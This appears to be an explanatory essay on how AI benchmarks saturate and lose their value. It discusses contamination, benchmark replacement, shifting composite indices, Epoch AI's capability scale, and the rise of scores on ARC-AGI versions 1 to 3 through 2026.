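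The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't show how much higher scores could go. In the study's data, from late 2025, the top five scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 questions, that gives an index of 0.88. (The study lists 564 questions for this test, which would make it 0.80.) The best score then rose another eight points. A high index can also mean that the leading companies' models are about equally good. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking.

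### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from large developers' technical reports and widely cited papers. Nearly half (29) had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. Fewer would have reached 0.7 with the full question counts, so the proportion depends on their method as well as on the benchmarks.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers considered all the benchmarks' properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because of how the index S is calculated. If the scores stay the same, adding questions makes the standard error smaller and lowers S.

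Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the questions does not prevent saturation. This is their most surprising finding, because many people regard hidden test sets as the main defence against inflated scores. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore shows that private benchmarks can saturate, but not whether hiding the questions delays saturation.

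Benchmarks with free-form answers did not last detectably longer than multiple-choice ones either. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age. The study names ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had not saturated, but by September 2026 all five models with a listed score on its first version had reached at least 97.5%.

### Why the scores bunch up

The simplest reason a benchmark saturates is that models have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues stress is good news. The best evidence for mastery comes from outside the test. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240. Nobody had published a proof of the new bound, so Astra can't have memorised one, which makes it easier to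 believe that its FrontierMath score reflects real skill.

Benchmarks also saturate because test questions leak into training data, a problem called contamination. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but translations and paraphrases are much harder to find. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues (2024) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions far more accurately than guessing could explain. Neither finding measures how much the exposure raised a particular score.

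One way to estimate contamination is to compare a model's results on old and new material. Astra, whose training data ends in April 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on software flaws from June to August 2026. Contamination would produce such a drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder. The new set contains 20 serious flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and OpenAI warns that some may not permit the required kind of attack, so a perfect score may be impossible. With only 20 tasks, chance could also shift the result by up to about 20 points in either direction.

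GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% in runs that less often hit the test's limit on the number of steps. This drop is consistent with both explanations, memorisation and difficulty. Testing a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public could help distinguish them, because it couldn't have memorised either set and any gap between its two scores would have to come from difficulty. Memorisation doesn't explain everything Astra did, because it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the newer test.

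Developers can also raise scores by training a model on a test's format, as NVIDIA's generated exercises may partly have done for GPQA. Akhtar and colleagues cite work in which models learned to pick the right option on some multiple-choice tests without reading the question. Hiding the test questions does little to prevent this kind of training, because the hidden questions usually resemble the published ones. That may be why the private benchmarks in the study looked no better than the public ones.

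Faulty questions can make scores bunch up below 100%, which can easily look like a limit of the models. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and one that scores 99% has probably seen the key. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, OpenAI found that the checks rejected correct solutions in many of the tasks that models often failed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, corrected answer keys in one of its tests and stopped another from counting slow but correct programs as failures.

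### How a test loses its value

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as something that depreciates, like a machine. In their model, the score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error from causes such as contamination, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. If B falls by half, the noise in the score doubles.

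B is a weighted sum over the questions. Each question contributes

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or become predictable. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match, and shrinks when the question is either too easy or too hard.

Esposito and Zhang don't specify φ, but a common choice in educational testing is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a top model answers correctly. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.038, or about 15% as much, at p = 0.96, Astra's score on GPQA Diamond. If all 198 questions were equally hard, researchers would now learn about as much from the whole set as they did from 30 of its questions when models got half of them right. If the questions had also half leaked (z = 0.5), the equivalent would be about 15 questions.

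In practice, the easier questions stop being useful first, so the remaining information comes from a few hard ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that the hard questions are expensive to replace, because only a few experts can write questions that a model with a graduate's knowledge of every science can't answer. They add that whoever pays for a good test gets only part of the benefit, since competitors, governments and customers can also use the results. A private test-maker therefore spends less on quality than would be best for society.

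The argument about underinvestment is standard economics and seems sound. The model's assumption of rising cost is plausible for exam questions, where someone has to know the answer, but less so for tasks whose solutions a computer can check. OpenAI did not have to invent harder flaws for the new ExploitBench, because researchers keep finding flaws in Chrome and an attack either works or doesn't. Still, the researcher Nathan Lambert sees the same imbalance in practice. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), he writes that raising scores is expensive but that the field has "a much clearer playbook for it" than for creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

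### Keeping the questions that models fail

When a test saturates, its makers or their rivals usually build a harder one. They collect candidate questions, give them to the best current models, throw out the ones the models answer correctly and publish the rest, so scores on the new test start low. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) relays advice from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, that frontier models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. He considers a test already dead if they start at 80%. The method also works with questions that people find easy, as in Google's Humanity's First Exam.

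Selecting questions that a model fails can exaggerate how much models later improve. Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 300 half the time. The test-maker gives it one attempt at each question and keeps the roughly 250 it fails, which are the 100 it never solves and about 150 of the uncertain ones. The model therefore starts with a score of zero on the new test. If it takes the test again, it gets about 75 of the uncertain questions right and scores about 30%, although the model hasn't changed. Giving it several attempts at each question during selection reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

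The procedure also increases the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the model can correctly answer 80% of the other 980. It fails the remaining 196. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 20 faulty questions, because its correct answers don't match the key. Unless human reviewers catch them, faulty questions rise from 2% of the candidates to about 9% of the finished test.

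Press also suggests aiming for questions so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero. Such a test would last longer, but on Esposito and Zhang's account it would be worthless until some models began to score above zero, because a question that every model fails can't be used to compare them. Measuring whether progress is slowing this year requires questions that current models sometimes answer correctly.

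### From MMLU to HLE-Diamond

MMLU is an exam-style test in 57 subjects, with four possible answers to each question, so guessing alone earns 25%. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on it in 2022, and El Filali and Bedar describe it as effectively solved by frontier models. Its successor, MMLU-Pro (2024), has harder questions and up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. By January 2026 MMLU-Pro was also too easy, and Artificial Analysis removed it from its index of model intelligence, VentureBeat reported.

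GPQA came out in November 2023, a few months before MMLU-Pro. Its Diamond set consists of questions that experts in the field answered correctly and most other highly educated people got wrong, even with access to the web. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. The best score was 88% by late 2025 and 96.0% in September 2026. Artificial Analysis dropped the test on 4 September, the day after Astra's release, calling it an exceptional evaluation that was now saturated.

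Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, generally accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise comes from a change in conditions, because Fable 5.2 could use tools, which make some questions easier. Choosing questions that earlier models had failed may also explain a small part of the rise, but no more than that, because the models used for screening still scored very low on the finished test.

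The same makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in tests by Artificial Analysis, which runs it without tools. Refining a test doesn't necessarily make it harder, and this score is unusually high for a replacement, close to what Press would call dead on arrival.

Each of these tests has its own scale. GPQA covers only biology, physics and chemistry, while MMLU and HLE range much more widely. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 57.2% on HLE with tools. Both scores are for the same model in the same month, so the 39-point gap reflects the difference between the tests. A plot of "the leading science benchmark" over time that switches from one test to the next will fall at the switch even though no model got worse.

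### An index whose parts change

An index that averages several tests seems to avoid this problem, but only if the tests in it stay the same. Artificial Analysis publishes one of the best-known indices and revised it repeatedly in 2026. The table shows five versions from that year.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro and two other tests removed, harder ones added | Top models at 50 or below, down from 73 |
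| 4.1 | June | Harder versions of three tests | Claude Opus 5: 61 (July) |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders, updated tasks | Claude Opus 5: 63; GPT-6 Astra: 61 |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond removed, two tests of office work added | Claude Fable 5.1 in first place |
| 5 | October | Two new tests, three upgraded, three removed | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 57 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower score than Claude Opus 5 because they were scored on different versions of the benchmark. Astra is the clearest case, since the same model went from 61.2 to 57 between versions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on version 5, nearly nine points less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash scored on version 4.1.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, about the same as Fable 5.1's 65.7 on version 4.1.1. A reader who compared the published scores without checking the versions would see a plateau, or even a decline.

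Scores can also go up without any change in the model. Opus 5 scored 61 when Artificial Analysis first tested it in July. It scored 63 two weeks later, after Artificial Analysis switched to newer AI models for grading answers and updated one set of tasks. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7.

Much of the drop in version 5 comes from removing questions that no longer separate the models. Artificial Analysis removed saturated and public questions from one of its knowledge tests, and it now uses only a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics test. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the test-maker deletes 50 that every model gets right, the model has 30 correct answers out of the remaining 50, and its score falls from 80% to 60%.

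Another part of the index scores models relative to each other. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, makes up 15% of version 5. AI judges compare pairs of submissions, and the results are used to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, the rating is converted to a score with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2,000, so a rating of 1,700 counts as 60%. The company says it may change the 500 and 2,000 as models improve.

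These revisions are legitimate. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a measure of how well models handle the ways people use them today, and questions that every model gets right don't help a customer choose between them. In version 5, the company also raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers from 40% to 60%, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But these changes make the index unsuitable for long-term comparisons, which the company acknowledged by launching a separate Progress Index that tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

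### Joining many tests on one scale

Epoch AI has used a continuous scale since 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

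Models that were run on more than one test make it possible to compare models that were run on different tests. For example, an old model might score 50% on an easy test and a new model 50% on a hard one, while a third model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model's scores place the hard test 20 points above the easy one in difficulty. The new model is therefore 20 points more capable than the old one, although both scored 50%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has the same 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed at 130, and GPT-5, fixed at 150.

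Slopes differ a good deal between tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The curve also flattens near the top. With a slope of 0.21, rising from 97% to 98% takes about two points of capability, as much as rising from 50% to 60%. On a test of 198 questions, going from 97% to 98% means getting only two more answers right, so a saturated test is an imprecise measure of a model's capability.

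The method's biggest assumption is that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but adopted it for simplicity. Their formula predicted scores fairly well on tests with plenty of data, but its errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This matters for the plateau dispute because the index can keep rising while one ability, such as lasting memory, stays at zero, and an ability that none of the tests measures does not affect the index.

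A similar scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) correlates at 0.93 with Epoch AI's across 504 models. The paper notes that almost any competent measure would also agree closely with Epoch AI's, so this result is only limited support for either scale. It also remains unclear whether capability is one dimension or several, because too few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but include only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

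*The Price of Intelligence* found that estimates were most certain for the best models, even though those models are close to the ceiling on many tests, which should make the estimates less certain. The typical error was less than half as large as for the weakest models, because researchers test the best models on far more benchmarks.

The formula also assumes that a test is equally hard for every model. If a benchmark's questions leak, the test becomes easier for newer models, and the formula counts the resulting gain in score as capability. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models, and that companies may publish only their best results. To reduce the effect of selective reporting, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Using many tests also reduces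 the influence of any one leaked benchmark on the total.

New benchmarks cause a different error. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, the data show that a test is hard but not how hard. The estimates change once more models score in the middle range. Because the method estimates difficulty and capability together, a model's capability score can then shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

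In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter objected that the index left out models from before 2023, so it had not shown that the scale could survive the saturation of the tests it relies on. Epoch AI plans to keep its two fixed points as it adds benchmarks, but connecting old tests to new ones also requires models with middling scores on both. If every model scored near 100% on the old tests and near zero on the new ones, there would be no way to tell how much harder the new tests were. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored near 100% on every test would be left off the scale until someone wrote harder ones.

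## ARC-AGI: one test in three versions, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. He wanted puzzles that almost anyone could solve but that a larger language model would keep failing, because he thought that scaling added memorised skill without adding the ability to deal with something new. Most test-makers who want to stay ahead of language models instead look for questions that are hard for people too, such as graduate physics. When ARC Prize launched the second version, Greg Kamradt of the foundation repeated Chollet's idea, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the test exposed gaps that "do not spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'". Each version therefore came with a prediction about what scaling would fail to do. By December 2026 the best models had scored above 95% on all three.

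### Version 1: coloured grids

A task in the first version consists of a few pairs of grids, usually three, and a test grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In an easy task, the first grid of each pair might show green outlines on black, and the second might show the same outlines with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The test-taker has to notice what changed and draw the matching output for the test grid. The test-taker gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct.

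Chollet wanted to isolate the ability to infer a new rule from very little evidence. Each task follows its own rule, so memorising old tasks shouldn't help, and three examples are far too few for the statistical learning that language models do on trillions of words. A solver needs only basic concepts that children typically have before the age of four. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a human baseline from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and between them solved every one.

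Larger language models made almost no progress for years, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Purpose-built programs did better. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024, competitors raised the best score on the private test set from 33% to 55.5%, partly by training a model further on each puzzle's examples during the test. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 5 December 2024) called ARC-AGI "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world".

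Fifteen days later, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The competition's target was 85%. He called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024).

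He didn't conclude that making models larger had worked. The technology site The Decoder reports that he argued models such as GPT-4.5 had grown enormously while their ARC scores barely moved. The abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, states, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper for the third version, reports that the newest models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first.

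These results are good evidence that more text prediction alone did not solve the puzzles. They are weaker evidence that pretraining had stopped helping, because o3 reasons with a pretrained model. They are not evidence against scaling in the wider sense that includes inference compute, since o3 gained 12 points from using more of it. OpenAI did not at first sell a model that performed this well. The o3 it released in 2025 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, according to test results quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

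A good score cannot by itself show that a system is general, because a narrow program can evidently have the skill that the grids measure. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 7 million parameters that got 45% on version 1. Another, with 76,000 parameters, got 20% after starting from random values for each puzzle and learning only from that puzzle's examples. Neither can write a sentence, but both scored well above GPT-4o's 5%, though the sets of tasks were not all the same.

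### Version 2: several rules at once

ARC Prize kept the format when it released the second version in March 2025. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* lists aims that included making the puzzles harder to solve by brute-force search, widening the useful range of scores and collecting results from people directly. The new tasks combine several rules, apply rules one after another, or use shapes as symbols. In the example of the green outlines, the fill colour might now depend on how many holes a shape has, and a key in one corner might show which colour goes with which number. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes this as testing the same ability at a higher level of complexity. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of these tasks, compared with 30 seconds for version 1.

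More than 400 untrained people tried the candidate tasks, and ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two of them had solved it within two attempts. The slogan that humans can solve 100% of version 2 means that every task passed this filter, not that any one person scores 100%. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that about a third of the tasks have more than one test grid, and that a person who solved just one of the grids counted towards the required two. Its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks that ARC Prize uses to rate models. The post recorded a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2, and its author thought that models had already overtaken people by then.

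When version 2 launched, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. The released version of o3 scored below 3%. The forum post on o3 called these results clear evidence that AI was far from human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not be evidence that AI was close to it.

Scores then rose in about a year and a half:

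- The best entry in the 2025 competition got 24% on the private tasks, at a cost of $0.20 per task.
- Late in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 31% at $0.81 per task. The startup Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per task, with software that had the model check and revise its own answers.
- In December 2025 Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).
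- ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6 at 95.0% in September.

Competitors with far less hardware scored nearly as high. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in that year's competition, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. All the winning systems can run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public tasks, which is another sign that solving the grids takes a skill that needn't come with general ability.

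ARC Prize says models came to score well on version 2 partly because they had been trained on ARC-style puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests how such training could work. A developer has a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then trains it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, a new private one is likely to resemble something the model has already seen.

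Gemini's remark is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because the puzzles had been public since 2019. The remark doesn't show how much that practice raised its score. But if such practice is enough for a high score, the test no longer isolates the ability Chollet designed it to measure, which is a weakness of the format as much as of the models.

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly a matter of engineering. They thought closing the efficiency gap would still take new scientific ideas, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained science fiction.

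### Version 3: games without instructions

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, rules or goal. A model's prompt contains only a statement that it is playing a game, an instruction to win, and directions for sending its moves. In the game tu93, for example, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and learns what those shapes do only by seeing what happens.

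The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names four abilities that the games should test: exploring, building a model of how the world works, deciding what to aim for, and planning. The grid puzzles already required players to model the rule, but players had all the evidence at the start and knew what counted as an answer. In the games, they have to gather the evidence and work out the goal themselves.

The designers banned letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers. Apart from the easy opening levels, they wanted random play to beat each level less than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked for games that were probably too alike, meaning that one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This check puts the program lengths in Chollet's definition of intelligence to practical use. To make practice on similar games less useful, the designers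 made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

The winner of a trial competition in the summer of 2025 scored 12.58% on hidden games with a small network that learned which moves changed the picture and kept trying those. This showed that the full version needed safeguards against that strategy. Large language models did far worse when the full version came out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

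### How a level becomes a score

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the model's number of moves and squares the result:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

Suppose that four people finish a level on their first try, in 18, 22, 30 and 45 moves. Under the rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline is the median, and with an even number of players it is the slower of the two in the middle, here 30. A model that also takes 30 moves scores 100%. With 40 moves it scores (30/40)², or 56%, and with 60 moves 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, when the level would be worth only 4%. A model that plays faster than the baseline can earn up to 115%. (The formula printed in the paper would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the scoring page both give 115%.)

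Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. If a model scores 100% on the first three levels and 56% on the fourth but never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.56) / 15, or 55%. The final result is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

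At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player on each level as the baseline and capped the score for a level at 100%. The Decoder noted at the time that playing faster than the baseline therefore earned no bonus. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. In the example above, the old baseline would have been 22 moves, and a model that took 40 would have scored 30% instead of 56%.

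ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, the shortest route depended on an early choice that players had no way to judge, so a single lucky run could set the baseline. Second, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize put the change's effect on scores at about half a percentage point for both people and models. The new rule is more lenient, but it can't explain the later rise in scores, because models released after the launch set still failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1%.

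### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% is again the result of filtering, because about ten members of the public tried each game and ARC Prize kept only those games in which at least two people completed every level.

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts were complete solutions, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% under the official rule.

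LessWrong user momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking" in *momom2's Shortform*, meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get a striking result. The user said the method guarantees a high human score and punishes anything slightly worse than human. The first complaint is right, since the 100% follows from how ARC Prize picked the games, but the gap was real. An average of 48% is still about a hundred times the best model's score at launch, even allowing for the public games being easier. The second complaint is overstated, since a model that needs a third more moves than the baseline still gets more than half the points.

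### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In a post about a prize round that closed on 30 June 2026, ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as easy for people and hard for "today's AI". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% at the start of September. Chollet had estimated that version 3 would last about a year, but it lasted a little over five months. Models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% in October and November.

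| Date in 2026 | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
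| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

The table, drawn from ARC Prize's results page, suggests that the games measure something the grids don't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have the same score on version 1 and are about two points apart on version 2. On version 3 they are 70 points apart, though part of that gap may come from the harness.

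Whether version 3 has been beaten also depends on the harness, since Astra's best score under the standard one was only 62.7%. ARC Prize had planned to rank models only under a single shared setup, but since September it has published scores under both setups. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score under the standard harness, 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% under the same harness. ARC Prize still thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

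ARC Prize also compared Astra's moves with those of the human players. In the setup that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize admitted that before the launch it had expected people to stay more efficient even once AI could finish the games, because a model would have to explore more. That still holds for brute-force programs, but the best language models usually play a game about as efficiently as a person once they have worked out how it functions.

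Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a series of changes to coloured mechanisms. This is a difficult case for the argument that language models cannot form a world model. The worlds are small and their rules exact, as in Othello, but Astra had to discover the rules during play instead of learning them from millions of games.

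By ARC Prize's chosen measure, which is based on the number of moves, Astra learns faster than people, but it costs about 27 times as much per game. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and promises to discount it as far as possible. The jump from 7.8% to 99.9% within two months could reflect general improvement, targeted practice, a change of harness, or all three.

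Entrants other than large companies also did well in the open competition. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the version 3 track with 72.56%, although nobody claimed the track's $700,000 grand prize. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open Chinese model, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The system did no training on the test games. It tried short series of moves, then saved the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out in files it could read later. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices and found no single component that explained the result.

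### What the games leave out, and version 4

In its post on the human tests, ARC Prize wrote, "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human," and offered the data as proof that AGI had not arrived. It explained that a score of 100% would mean that an AI had beaten every level at least as efficiently as the median human. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, though it could have been slower than the median human on a few levels, because extra credit for fast levels can now make up for slow ones. The data therefore no longer proves that AGI has not arrived, at least when models keep their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize had said at the launch that mastering the games would not prove that AGI had arrived either.

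ARC Prize lists the games' fixed rules and definite goals as limits of the test. The games are also short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and testers had at most 30 minutes. A player has to carry lessons from one level to the next but doesn't have to remember them a week later, so a model with frozen weights can get a perfect score.

ARC Prize said in its 2025 announcements that future versions would work towards closing the gap between people and AI. After Astra's result, it named recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation as subjects for the next benchmark. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should appear in the first quarter of 2027 and will concern the "invention gap", the organisers' term for coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The organisers accept that AI can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite the proof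 of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

Such a test would be harder to build than the first three. A program can check whether a grid is right or a level is complete, but there is no answer key for an idea nobody has had yet. The human baseline would also be a problem, because ARC Prize has always chosen tasks that ordinary people can do within minutes, and few of those people could invent something new in a 90-minute session.

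## When a harder test is a moved goalpost

ARC Prize responded to Astra's near-perfect score on its third test by planning a fourth. To someone who thinks AGI has arrived, this looks like moving the goalposts, or changing what counts as success after somebody has met the earlier standard. But people also replace tests for good reasons. Sometimes a test can no longer separate better models from worse ones. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond for this reason, while still wanting to know which models were better. Other times, people discover that a test never measured what they thought it did. A doctor who learns that a blood test also reacts to a harmless protein will stop trusting it, even for patients who have already tested positive.

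These changes look alike from the outside because, in each case, a machine passes a test and somebody says the pass doesn't count. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes two ways to see this: people may be redefining intelligence to exclude the latest machine, or they may be learning more about what intelligence is. To tell which, we have to look at what they said before the machine passed.

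### What chess was supposed to prove

The "AI effect" is people's tendency to stop thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) says the effect occurs because what people find exceptional changes as machines improve.

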